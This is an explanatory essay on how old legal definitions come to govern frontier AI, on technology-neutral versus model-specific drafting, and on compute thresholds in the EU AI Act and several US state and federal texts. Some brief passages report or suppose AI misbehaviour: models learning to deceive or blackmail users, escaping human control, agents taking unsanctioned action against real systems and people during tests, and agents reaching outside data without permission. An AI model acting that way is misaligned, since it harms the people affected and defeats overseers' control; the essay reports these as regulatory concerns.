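# How Legal Definitions Written for Older Technologies Come to Govern Frontier AI

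## What a legal definition does, and how its reach changes

A statutory definition states what a word in a law covers, and so determines who and what the law applies to. It usually appears near the start of the law and imposes no duties itself. The duties come later and apply only to the people and things the definition covers.

Many of the laws that now govern what a company may do with an AI model were written before the model existed. They include copyright exceptions for data analysis and rules on automated decisions, product liability, export controls and defence procurement. Definitional drift is the process by which a definition in such a law comes to govern a technology its drafters did not have in mind.

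In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether an aeroplane was a "motor vehicle". A 1919 federal law made it a crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across state lines, and defined the term as cars, lorries, motorcycles and any other self-propelled vehicle not designed to run on rails. A trial court had convicted William McBoyle under this law of taking a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. Read literally, the definition covered aeroplanes, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because it thought "vehicle" in everyday speech meant something that moves on land. Congress added aircraft to the law in 1945.

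A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. To train a model, developers use computers to process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model predicts the data well. The amount of arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. FLOP counts a total, but people often confuse it with operations per second, which measure a computer's speed. Several laws use training compute as a stand-in for how capable a model is. SB 53, the frontier AI law that California enacted in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations.

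### Four routes of drift

Old definitions come to govern new technology in at least four ways.

1. A court or agency reads old words to cover a new thing. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT from the country under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law of 2016.
2. A new law copies an old definition or refers to it. Congress took its 2020 definition of artificial intelligence from a non-binding international recommendation of the year before.
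3. Legislators redraft a bill midway to take in a new technology. The EU did this to its AI Act after ChatGPT appeared.
4. An official applies old words to one company by order, as when the US government used export controls in June 2026 against Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The Italian case shows that a regulator may need little from a definition of AI to restrict an AI service. The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, and the authority objected to how OpenAI had collected and processed such data to train GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The service came back after OpenAI added disclosures. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) points out that the authority restricted the service but did not address the personal data that may already have been embedded in the model.

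In the United States, judges rather than agencies now more often decide what an ambiguous statute means. Until 2024, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*.

When a legislature redrafts a bill to cover a new technology, it chooses the words itself, but the technology can still end up in a category separate from the bill's original scheme. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so that software for marking exams, for example, would carry heavier duties than a spam filter. ChatGPT, which came out after the proposal, had no single purpose. *Defining Technologies of Our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the policy organisation Aspen Digital, describes negotiations that ran to the last minute. Parliament wanted public disclosures for every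 foundation model (roughly, every general-purpose one). The Council, where the member governments sit, preferred a voluntary code, and the Commission proposed tiers. The final text has tiers. It adds a separate category for general-purpose AI models, defined by their ability to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and places extra duties on those that pose "systemic risk".

The old purpose-based rules stayed in place alongside the new category. The handbook gives an example from the researchers Claire Boine and David Rolnick, in which a schoolteacher uses a general-purpose chatbot to assess pupils. Anyone who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can legally become its "provider", and the Act requires providers to meet risk management and documentation duties. It is unclear whether those duties would fall on the teacher or the school.

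### How definitions get copied

Copying deserves the most attention because it is so common and hard to see. Aspen Digital interviewed legislative staff and found the same wording in laws with very different goals, often without the companion terms that limited it in the original law. Cavello and colleagues sort nearly all the AI definitions in existing or proposed law into four families.

The oldest line of definitions starts with the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act, the US defence statute of 2018. Its definition has five overlapping parts. One covers any artificial system that copes with unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that learns from data. Another covers any set of techniques, including machine learning, that is meant to approximate a cognitive task. This breadth suited the Defense Department, which wanted a common label for budgets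 and for the remit of one senior official. Regulation needs more precision, and the handbook describes it as a problem that later drafters used the same text as a template for regulation. An act of 2022 and a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office both still refer to the 2018 wording, although Congress had adopted a newer definition before either was issued.

That newer definition belongs to the most influential family, which comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental body that sets policy standards for mostly wealthy countries. Its 2019 recommendation described an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect its surroundings. OECD recommendations aren't binding, but Congress copied the sentence almost unchanged into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and Presidents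 Biden and Trump used that act's definition in a total of six executive orders from 2023 to 2025. Several states have passed laws with similar definitions.

In 2023 the OECD revised its definition, dropping the condition that humans define the objectives and adding "content" to the list of outputs. The US federal definition, copied from the earlier text, was not updated, so it does not mention generating text or images. The handbook argues that it still covers generative AI, because a model generates text by predicting. That is probably right, though a litigant could dispute it. Custis, in *OECD Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, lists the EU AI Act among the users of the 2019 wording, but the Act as adopted follows the 2023 revision almost word for word.

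The next family of definitions comes from the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill that never passed. It would have regulated "automated decision systems", meaning computational processes that make a decision affecting consumers or help a person make one. Because the definition depends on a system's effect on people and not on its technique, it needed no update when ChatGPT arrived. Bills in Washington state, Connecticut and California followed it, and California's privacy regulator drew on the same family for the rules on automated decision-making technology that it completed in 2025. Critics complained that the definition would cover a spreadsheet. Cavello and colleagues agree that it would, but reply that a spreadsheet matters a great deal when someone uses it to make a consequential decision. The 2022 version of the bill kept the broad definition but narrowed the bill's reach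 by company size and by a list of "critical decisions" on subjects such as housing, jobs and credit.

The newest family of definitions centers on the EU's general-purpose AI model and includes SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. Drafters borrowed more loosely here, and in several directions. California's drafters adapted the term "foundation model" from a 2021 Stanford paper, removed the technical detail and added the compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also belongs to this family. It identified models by the dangerous tasks they could perform, such as helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or escaping human control through deception.

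Regulators and standards bodies that copy a definition also copy its gaps. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 official documents and 37 academic studies, and traced most of the definitions in regulations and technical standards back to the OECD. They counted 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term, but only 43 of an AI model, and many of those described a model only as part of a system. This shortage is awkward for frontier AI because one company may train the model and another may sell the product. Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as the trained weights and their architecture, and a system as the model plus whatever turns it into a usable product, such as an interface. In a Chinese dispute over the companion app AlienChat, a court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material but did not fault the underlying model, because it found that components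 of the app had drawn out the behaviour.

A law can also borrow definitions from another text by reference, and its reach may then change when somebody else amends that text. The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, including marine equipment. The marine equipment directive defines its subject through international maritime conventions "in their up-to-date version". Weitzel, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a software developer would have to read maritime treaties to map the high-risk class completely. A decision at the International Maritime Organization can also alter what counts as high-risk AI in Europe without a vote on the AI Act.

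### Casting too wide or too narrow

Weitzel, a legal scholar writing in the *Wayne Law Review*, collected 100 AI laws, strategies and international agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies and coded their definitions word by word. Thirty-two of the texts turned out to define nothing. Among the 100, 54 mention autonomy or decision-making, 36 refer to imitating human abilities, and 17 name a technical method. A quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would, on Weitzel's reading, make a dollar-store calculator an AI. (The quarter is a share of jurisdictions, so it does not mean 25 of the 100 texts.)

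The argument goes through the definition phrase by phrase. A sundial is "engineered" because someone designed it on astronomical principles. Even a trace of autonomy satisfies "varying levels of autonomy". Any working machine meets the requirement that a system's output be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

This finding is based only on the wording of the definitions, and it overstates how broadly courts would apply them. The definition in *McBoyle* literally fitted an aeroplane, but the judges declined to apply it, and a judge would find it easier to exclude a calculator from a definition of AI. Falling within the definition of AI also usually has little effect by itself. The duties tend to depend on companion terms such as "high-risk", and Weitzel concedes that a loose reading of "system" in the EU Act is unlikely to matter unless a high-risk system is involved. The survey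 was also compiled by hand and includes many non-binding strategies and declarations. It does show that legislators have seldom managed to describe AI in a way that separates it from ordinary software.

Lawyers call a definition over-inclusive when it covers more than the law's purpose requires, and under-inclusive when it leaves out something the purpose requires. The 1919 theft law, as the Court read it, was under-inclusive because it left out aeroplanes, and a stolen aeroplane is as much a loss as a stolen car. In Weitzel's modern example, a law against abusive images that named generative adversarial networks, a common way of making synthetic pictures in 2018, would have missed the diffusion models that had replaced them by 2024.

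The same legal definition can cover too much and too little. A law covering machines that imitate human intelligence would include ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with a page-and-a-half script that persuaded some users it understood them, but could miss a far more powerful system whose abilities do not resemble a person's. Because some error is unavoidable, Weitzel advises legislators to consider the stakes when deciding whether to err toward a broad or a narrow definition. Rules on autonomous weapons should err toward broad definitions, because a developer who evades them could do terrible harm. Rules on telemarketing can use narrower ones, because a few extra sales calls matter less than compliance costs for every maker of a mobile app.

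### Four tests

Whether drift helps or hinders the oversight of frontier AI depends on more than whether the words fit. Four questions separate the cases.

- Does the definition reach frontier models? It may reach the finished product and leave out the model, or reach the company that deploys a model and leave out the one that trained it.
- Does it bite before harm occurs? Some laws require a step before release, while others give a remedy to people already hurt. For a harm as large as a biological attack, a remedy afterwards is worth little.
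- Does the duty address the danger? A law can cover a model squarely and still ask only for something unrelated to what makes the model dangerous.
- Who decides, and by what process? The answer may be a legislature after years of debate, a judge in a single dispute, or an official acting within days. The process affects how quickly a mistake gets corrected and whether the company has a chance to answer.

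In the Italian action against ChatGPT, the GDPR applied to the company that trained the model, but the authority acted on a service that was already open to the public. The duty concerned personal data, so a chatbot could comply with it fully and still help someone make a weapon. A single national regulator made the decision, and it let the service return once OpenAI had changed its disclosures.

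## The case for technology-neutral drafting

A technology-neutral rule defines its scope by function, effect or conduct, without naming a technique or product. The 1919 theft law in *McBoyle* named cars, lorries and motorcycles. If Congress had instead made it a crime to carry any stolen goods across state lines, the law would have covered McBoyle's aeroplane, and Congress would not have needed to amend it in 1945 to add aircraft.

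Many lawmakers treat technology-neutral drafting as good practice. Almada, in *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation*, calls technology neutrality a popular slogan in EU digital lawmaking. It appears in the European Commission's drafting guidelines, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

### Why drafters prefer it

Technology-neutral drafting has worked well for electronic signatures. In 1995 Utah passed a law recognising computer signatures, but only those made with public-key cryptography, in which the signer uses a secret digital key and a licensed company vouches for the key's owner. Other states wrote their own versions. In 2000 Congress overrode state laws of this kind with the E-Sign Act, which accepts any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign. Utah repealed its statute in 2006. The federal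 definition has not changed, and it covers signing a lease by dragging a fingertip across a phone, which few people imagined in 2000.

Birnhack's *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* (2012) uses signatures to explain three common arguments for neutrality. The main one is flexibility. Technology changes faster than legislatures act, so a law that names a technique will soon be out of date. Describing the function instead may let the law cover the next invention too.

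Another argument is that technology-neutral drafting protects innovation. If only one kind of signature had legal force, rival companies would have little reason to develop a better one. Users might also stay with the approved technique after better ones appeared, because switching is expensive. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout solved a problem in mechanical typewriters and is still used long after they were replaced. Companies can also avoid a law that attaches duties to a named technique by designing a product that does the same job but falls outside the definition.

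Birnhack's last argument is harmonisation. If each state had chosen its own signature technology, a contract valid in one might have been invalid in another.

Neutral rules are also fair because they treat like conduct alike. Dickinson (2026) points out in *Law Proofing the Future* that robbery is the same wrong whether the robber carries a sword or a 3D-printed gun. The legal scholar Orin Kerr makes a similar point about policing in his defense of the third-party doctrine, under which the US Constitution generally does not protect information that a person has handed to a company, such as the numbers they dial. Kerr argues that because the doctrine is neutral, criminals cannot use new technology to upset the constitutional balance between security and privacy. A critic at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disagrees with Kerr about the doctrine.

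Technology-neutral laws also cover new practices before a legislature can respond to them. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and the commission has long read that ban to cover any claim likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. When online shops began showing countdown timers for sales that had no deadline, the commission already had the power to act.

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, uses early American lift laws to warn against writing rules for a specific technology. A 1901 Minnesota law required licensed lift operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. New York barred women from operating lifts before seven in the morning. Many states set a minimum age of 18 for anyone running a lift faster than 200 feet a minute. All of these rules assumed that a lift needs an operator. Dickinson also expects large companies to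 shape any law written specially for their industry, and expects such a law to be hard to repeal once it is obsolete.

The lift rules are a slightly unfair sample, because some of the same statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors, which modern lifts still have. Legislators who write for a particular machine sometimes identify its real danger, and then a specific rule can last as long as a general one.

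### Neutral in what respect?

Supporters of neutrality do not all want the same thing. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found that they use the word in several divergent senses. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, in work that Birnhack summarises, separated four purposes that a neutral rule may serve:

- It may demand a result and leave people free to choose the means.
- It may treat different ways of doing something as equivalent, such as signing on paper and signing online.
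- It may avoid discriminating between technologies that have the same effects.
- It may leave room for technologies that nobody has invented yet.

A rule can be neutral in its wording but not in its effects. US copyright law's drafters deliberately avoided tying authors' rights to the technology of the 1960s, so the statute protects works fixed in any medium "now known or later developed". But someone who reads a paper book makes no copy, while someone who reads the same book on a screen makes one in the computer's memory. A neutrally worded rule against unauthorised copying can therefore reach the second reader and never the first. Craig, in *Technological Neutrality*, argues on similar grounds that extending a right seamlessly into each new medium is not true neutrality, and that rights have to be recalibrated as circumstances change to keep the law's effects constant.

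Technology neutrality can also mean two things when applied to AI, neutrality among kinds of AI or neutrality between AI and everything else, so people invoke it both to praise a law about AI and to argue against having one. Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, uses the first sense. He describes the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system as future-proof and technology-neutral, because it depends on what a system can do and not on how engineers built it. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, uses the second sense and opposes any regulation of AI as such, whether by Congress or by the states.

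### When neutral words stretch too far

In Brookings' *Administration wiretap proposal hits the right issues but goes too far*, a former US official explains that a pen register was originally a machine in which the clicks of a rotary telephone moved a pen across paper. Police used it to list the numbers that someone had called. Because the list did not include the conversation, American law let police obtain it much more easily than a wiretap. A 1986 statute defined the device by its attachment to a telephone line.

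In 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress rewrote the definition in technology-neutral terms. It now covers any device or process that records the dialling, routing, addressing or signalling information of a communication, as long as it does not record the contents. The foreign intelligence statute borrows this definition by reference, so that statute's reach grew too. The Brookings article had urged Congress to hold hearings on the proposals, or at least to let any rushed law lapse after two years, but Congress passed the new definition with no expiry date.

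The government later persuaded the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve the bulk collection of international internet metadata, such as the addresses on emails, under this authority, according to a Cato Institute article on the surveillance laws. The programme ran until the end of 2011, according to Common Dreams (2015), a progressive news site, and the legal standard required only that the information be likely to be relevant to an investigation.

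The neutral text aged badly in this case. Its flexibility allowed a rule with weak safeguards, tolerable for a list of calls from one telephone, to support collection on a vastly larger scale. Part of the problem was the word "relevant", which the court also read broadly. A stricter standard would have limited the damage even under the neutral definition.

In 2010, the American law professor Paul Ohm argued against technology-neutral surveillance laws because of this kind of concern. According to Birnhack, Ohm thinks that some technical differences deserve different legal treatment and that specific laws usefully limit the executive. When a new technique falls outside a specific statute, officials have to return to Congress, where the debate is open and the public can take part. Ohm therefore considers it a safeguard that specific statutes go out of date, though supporters of neutrality count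 this as a defect.

Ohm's argument works best for laws that give power to the government, because a gap in such a law protects citizens until legislators have considered the question. When a law restrains companies, a gap leaves the public exposed in the meantime. Ohm's reasoning would therefore count against an official who stretches export controls to reach a frontier AI model, but it gives much less help to a developer who says that no safety law applies.

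### Hidden assumptions

Birnhack objects that a law can assume a particular technology without naming it. That assumption usually becomes visible only when the technology changes. To find it earlier, Birnhack proposes "reverse engineering" the law, which means reading its central terms and asking what sort of machine they assume.

Birnhack examines the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, the forerunner of the GDPR, and finds two assumptions about personal data. The first is that data moves in a line, with one organisation collecting, storing and using it before passing it to another, and somebody responsible at each stage. The second is that the data sits in a database. Birnhack still judges the Directive more technology-neutral than one would expect of a text from the early 1990s with roots in 1970s laws, but concludes that drafters can achieve neutrality only in part.

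A database has a record for each person, which a clerk can find, correct or delete. A large language model is different because training spreads a document's influence across billions of weights, so it is unclear what a right to erase one's record would apply to. This difficulty lies behind the Italian order against ChatGPT, which, as Sun and colleagues noted, addressed the service but not the model. The GDPR's neutral wording was broad enough to give the regulator jurisdiction, but its remedies were suited to older technology.

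Identity policy has had the same problem. *On technology neutral policies for e–identity*, a study based on UK experience, concludes that technology-neutral law copes badly with discontinuous change. One of its examples is zero-knowledge systems, which let people prove a fact, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else about themselves. A rule that assumes identity checks involve handing over documents would barely cover these systems, however generally it was worded.

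*Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (Greenberg, 2016) challenges the principle that courts should treat old and new technologies equally when deciding copyright liability. A reply in the same law review, *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, accepts much of Greenberg's analysis but attributes some of the errors to judges who departed from neutrality.

The Aereo case shows how hard it can be to tell whether unequal treatment comes from a statute's drafting or from the judges who apply it. Aereo rented each subscriber a tiny antenna for watching broadcast television over the internet. In 2014 the US Supreme Court held that this infringed copyright, largely because the service so closely resembled cable television. Aereo then asked for the statutory licence that lets cable companies retransmit broadcasts for a set fee, and a federal court refused. Despite the statute's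 neutral wording, Aereo was treated like a cable company for liability but not for the licence.

### The price in certainty

Neutral rules also make it harder to know in advance what the law requires. Birnhack notes that a developer who cannot predict how a broad rule will apply may abandon a useful project, though nobody has measured how often this happens. According to *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015), performance standards, which state a result and leave the method open, may leave small firms in particular guessing which equipment would comply. Some regulators deal with this by listing examples that will pass while still allowing others.

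Koops's *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006) treats technology neutrality as a trade-off between a law that lasts and a law that people can predict. The right balance depends on the purpose of the rule, how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need certainty. Koops prefers to combine an abstract statute with concrete rules beneath it and to review both periodically.

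The US Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 crudely combines specific and technology-neutral wording in a single definition. It covers businesses that supply "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". The first part made it clear to rental shops that the Act applied to them. In 2012 a federal court used the second part to apply the Act to Hulu, a streaming service, reasoning that Congress had cared about the content people watched regardless of how it reached them.

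### Whether existing law is enough for AI

People from different political directions apply the case for neutrality when they argue that existing law already covers AI. In April 2023 four US agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, declared that their existing powers extended to automated systems. An employer could not, for example, escape discrimination law by letting software reject applicants. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, are sharply critical of the industry and argue that AI companies are, or should be, subject to the same negligence, consumer protection and competition law as any other business. They think talk of autonomous AI helps companies avoid these laws. They cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents went onto the internet to examine datasets held by the AI platform Hugging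 Face. In their view this was a corporate security failure that people discussed as if it were a quirk of the software.

Dickinson makes the most complete legal version of the argument, beginning with defamation. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. No human wrote the sentence, but defamation law has never required a human author. Liability depends on whether the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault in doing so. In 1983, a Georgia court found a telephone company liable for printing a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear" in its directory. On the same principle, the maker of a language model is liable if defective design caused the falsehood, or if the company learned of it and could have corrected it but did not.

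Courts have started to apply these rules. In May 2025 a Georgia judge rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge did not need an AI statute to decide the case. The ruling rested on ordinary grounds, including that the journalist who received the statement had not believed it and that Walters had not shown negligence.

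Dickinson accepts that AI strains the law where nobody can say what went wrong. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that does not exist. The cause might be the code, the training data or an unforeseeable interaction between parts. Dickinson lists several responses that judges already know, without choosing among them:

- leave the loss where it falls, as the law does with many accidents
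- impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault
- presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without it, so that the company must prove its innocence
- compare the AI's safety record with the average for humans and other AI systems doing the same task

The argument is convincing for libel, fraud, biased hiring and most car crashes, because these harm identifiable people, the law already recognizes them, and a company can usually pay the damages. Even here, the protection depends on who enforces it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that harm one group more than another and don't require proof of intent. The order left the statutes unchanged but reduced their practical effect on AI, because disparate impact is the most natural claim to bring against a biased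 algorithm.

Existing law would be enough to handle the worst dangers of frontier models only if, among other things, the harm gave somebody a legal claim. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, generally compensates injury, so if a model evades its developer's controls but hurts nobody, there may be no one who can sue, even though the event would be a clear warning to regulators.

The developer would also have to be able to pay. The threat of damages makes companies careful only up to what they can lose. A company worth $100 billion faces the same bankruptcy whether its model contributes to $100 billion of harm or $10 trillion. Dickinson suggests that private insurance can cover losses for which no one is at fault. Insurance works for cars because accidents are frequent and mostly independent, so insurers can estimate the cost. Nobody has comparable data on pandemics that an AI model helped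 someone start.

Outsiders would need to learn about dangerous abilities before anyone used them. Lawsuits force companies to disclose documents, but usually after the injury. General negligence law does not require a developer to tell the government that its unreleased model can help design a weapon. Nuclear regulators face a similar problem with performance standards. They cannot wait to see whether a reactor melts down, so they inspect designs and procedures beforehand.

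For technology-neutral drafting to work, courts would also have to settle questions while the answers still mattered. Luccioni and LaCroix find that consumer protection rulings on AI remain isolated and confined to a few jurisdictions, and they want new, targeted laws alongside existing ones. Many disputes end without any ruling. For example, the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its model had falsely said he was at the 2021 Capitol riot, and Meta settled within months.

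These conditions probably do not all hold now, and the middle two look weakest. Dickinson's best reply is that legislators know too little to do better. They must guess where the technology is going, and their guesses will become fixed in law. This is a serious objection to any rule that prescribes how developers should build a model. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to report what a developer's own safety tests find, because lawmakers can impose that duty without knowing the results in advance.

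## The case for writing rules for frontier models or their developers

A law that requires developers to report safety tests must define which developers it covers. Capability-specific drafting does this by describing the model, either through its capabilities or through a proxy such as training compute. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have adopted such definitions, and Congress has draft bills.

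### Why start with the model

Most older laws apply when a person does something with a product, such as rejecting a job applicant or publishing a falsehood, but a model can acquire dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company has used it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, gives deception as an example. If a model learns to deceive people, it will probably learn this in training, and its users will have little means of noticing. Some of those users may be its victims, so a law that put the duty on users would make the target of a blackmail attempt responsible for preventing it.

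*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites July 2026 disclosures in which the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers described AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. No customer was involved, so a law triggered by a sale or a decision about a consumer would not have applied.

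The same model may also be built into many products. Whether it can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls, but the images may turn up in any country the model reaches. A regulator who looks only at finished products has to find the same flaw separately in each one.

So few companies develop frontier models that a law could regulate them directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number in the United States at five to ten, with costs in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They contrast this small group with those covered by HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required developers, distributors and most business users of AI to write impact assessments when a system could materially affect someone's access to work, credit or insurance. On their reading, an employer might owe an assessment for advertising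 a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advert. A judge might refuse to read the bill so broadly, as the Supreme Court refused to treat an aeroplane as a vehicle, but an employer could not count on that.

Clear scope also lets companies know whether a law applies to them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that “frontier model” has no self-evident meaning. If a law used the term without defining it, some companies would do more than the law required and others would break it by accident. California's legislature addressed this concern in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The state's technology department must advise every year on whether the law's definitions need updating. It must consider whether a company can tell before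 training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check.

A clear definition does not make the duties clear, though. New York's frontier AI bill already had a numerical threshold when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

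Legislators must also act on thin evidence. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cites a warning from the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. SB 53 responds mainly by requiring disclosure. As the committee notes, developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard for how well they must manage them.

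### What a definition can contain

Bullock and colleagues identify five kinds of criteria that drafters can use in a definition. The most popular is technical inputs, such as the compute used to train a model. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts and regulators can verify it, which leaves little room for dispute. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A company can keep its training compute just under a legal threshold. Better algorithms can also produce a strong model well below the threshold, as probably happened with OpenAI's o1-mini in 2024.

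The number of model weights and the size of the dataset have similar strengths to training compute but track performance less closely. A rule can also use the type of data to target a specific concern. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a general threshold of 10^26 operations but a threshold of 10^23, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

A definition can instead refer to capability directly. The May draft of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, did this by covering any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Progress in algorithms would not have made that test obsolete. But benchmarks, the sets of questions used to compare models, measure general ability poorly, and nobody can run them on a model that does not exist yet.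 A capability test therefore suits rules about release better than rules about training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one.

Risk is even closer to what legislators care about. A definition based on risk could exclude a very capable model that is demonstrably harmless, while one based on compute or general capability could not. But risk is even harder to measure than capability. As a compromise, Biden's order listed dangerous tasks but did not specify how much danger was too much.

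Bullock and colleagues also consider "epistemic elements", which depend on how well people understand a model. The Toxic Substances Control Act, a US law on chemicals, works this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known chemicals, and any chemical not on it counts as new and needs clearance. Similarly, a model would be "frontier" until regulators became familiar with it, so the category would change without amendments to the law. It is hard to decide who understands a model well enough to remove it from the category. The 10^26 threshold began as a rough version of this idea. In 2024 the most capable models had used about 5×10^25 operations or fewer, so a model above the threshold would have used at least twice as many as any model regulators had seen.

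Lastly, a definition can consider how people use the model. The EU treats the number of registered users as one sign of systemic risk, which makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users. But that number is of little use for judging a model that helps one person make a weapon, and a developer does not know it in advance. Bullock and colleagues think use seldom works as the only criterion.

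Drafters must also choose how to combine the tests in a definition, because adding a test can either widen or narrow its coverage. The May draft of SB 1047 covered models that passed either a compute test or a capability test, so the capability test widened coverage. The final version dropped the capability test and covered only models that passed the compute test and cost more than $100 million in computing. In 2024 the cost condition excluded no models, because 10^26 operations already cost more than that. As computing became cheaper, the cost condition would have excluded more and more models.

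### The current texts

Article 3 of the EU AI Act requires a general-purpose AI model to show "significant generality" and to perform many tasks competently. It mentions large-scale self-supervised training, in which a model learns from raw data without human labels, as an example. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if technical evaluation shows "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high impact capabilities. Compute alone can therefore put a model in this category, but the Commission can also include a model below the threshold, based on seven criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users.

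The American texts are more rigid. SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share nearly identical definitions. Each defines a "foundation model" as one with broad training data, general outputs and adaptability to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large" frontier developer and has many more duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws together amount to a national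 standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in all three states.

The main federal text is the 22 July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Obernolte. It keeps the compute threshold but sorts companies by both revenue and spending over 36 months.

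| Text | Model test | Company test for the heavier duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | None | Adopted 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Foundation model above 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect January 2027 |
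| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, July 2026 draft | Foundation model above 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending; an upper tier at $5 billion and $10 billion | Bill |

New York's law was broader before it was amended. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes the version that the legislature passed in June 2025. Under that version, a frontier model had to have cost more than $100 million in computing, and the duties fell on any company that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. According to the National Law Review, it also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a large model's outputs to give it similar abilities.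 The amendments that Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and do not mention distillation. A company that copies a frontier model's abilities with little compute of its own would now probably fall outside all three state laws.

The federal draft still uses the 2020 act's definition of artificial intelligence, with its superseded OECD wording. It also misprints the compute threshold as 10 multiplied by 26, or 260 operations, which would make every foundation model a frontier model. A court would almost certainly read the number as 10^26, and the revenue and spending tests would still exempt small firms from the main duties.

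### Two models compared

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue uses 4×10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model, which it offers in Europe and the United States. The model is at four times the EU's compute threshold, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. It is at only 40% of the American threshold, so none of the three state laws covers it, and neither would the federal bill. The company's revenue is four times the states' $500 million threshold, but that threshold only separates larger from smaller companies among those that already have a frontier model.

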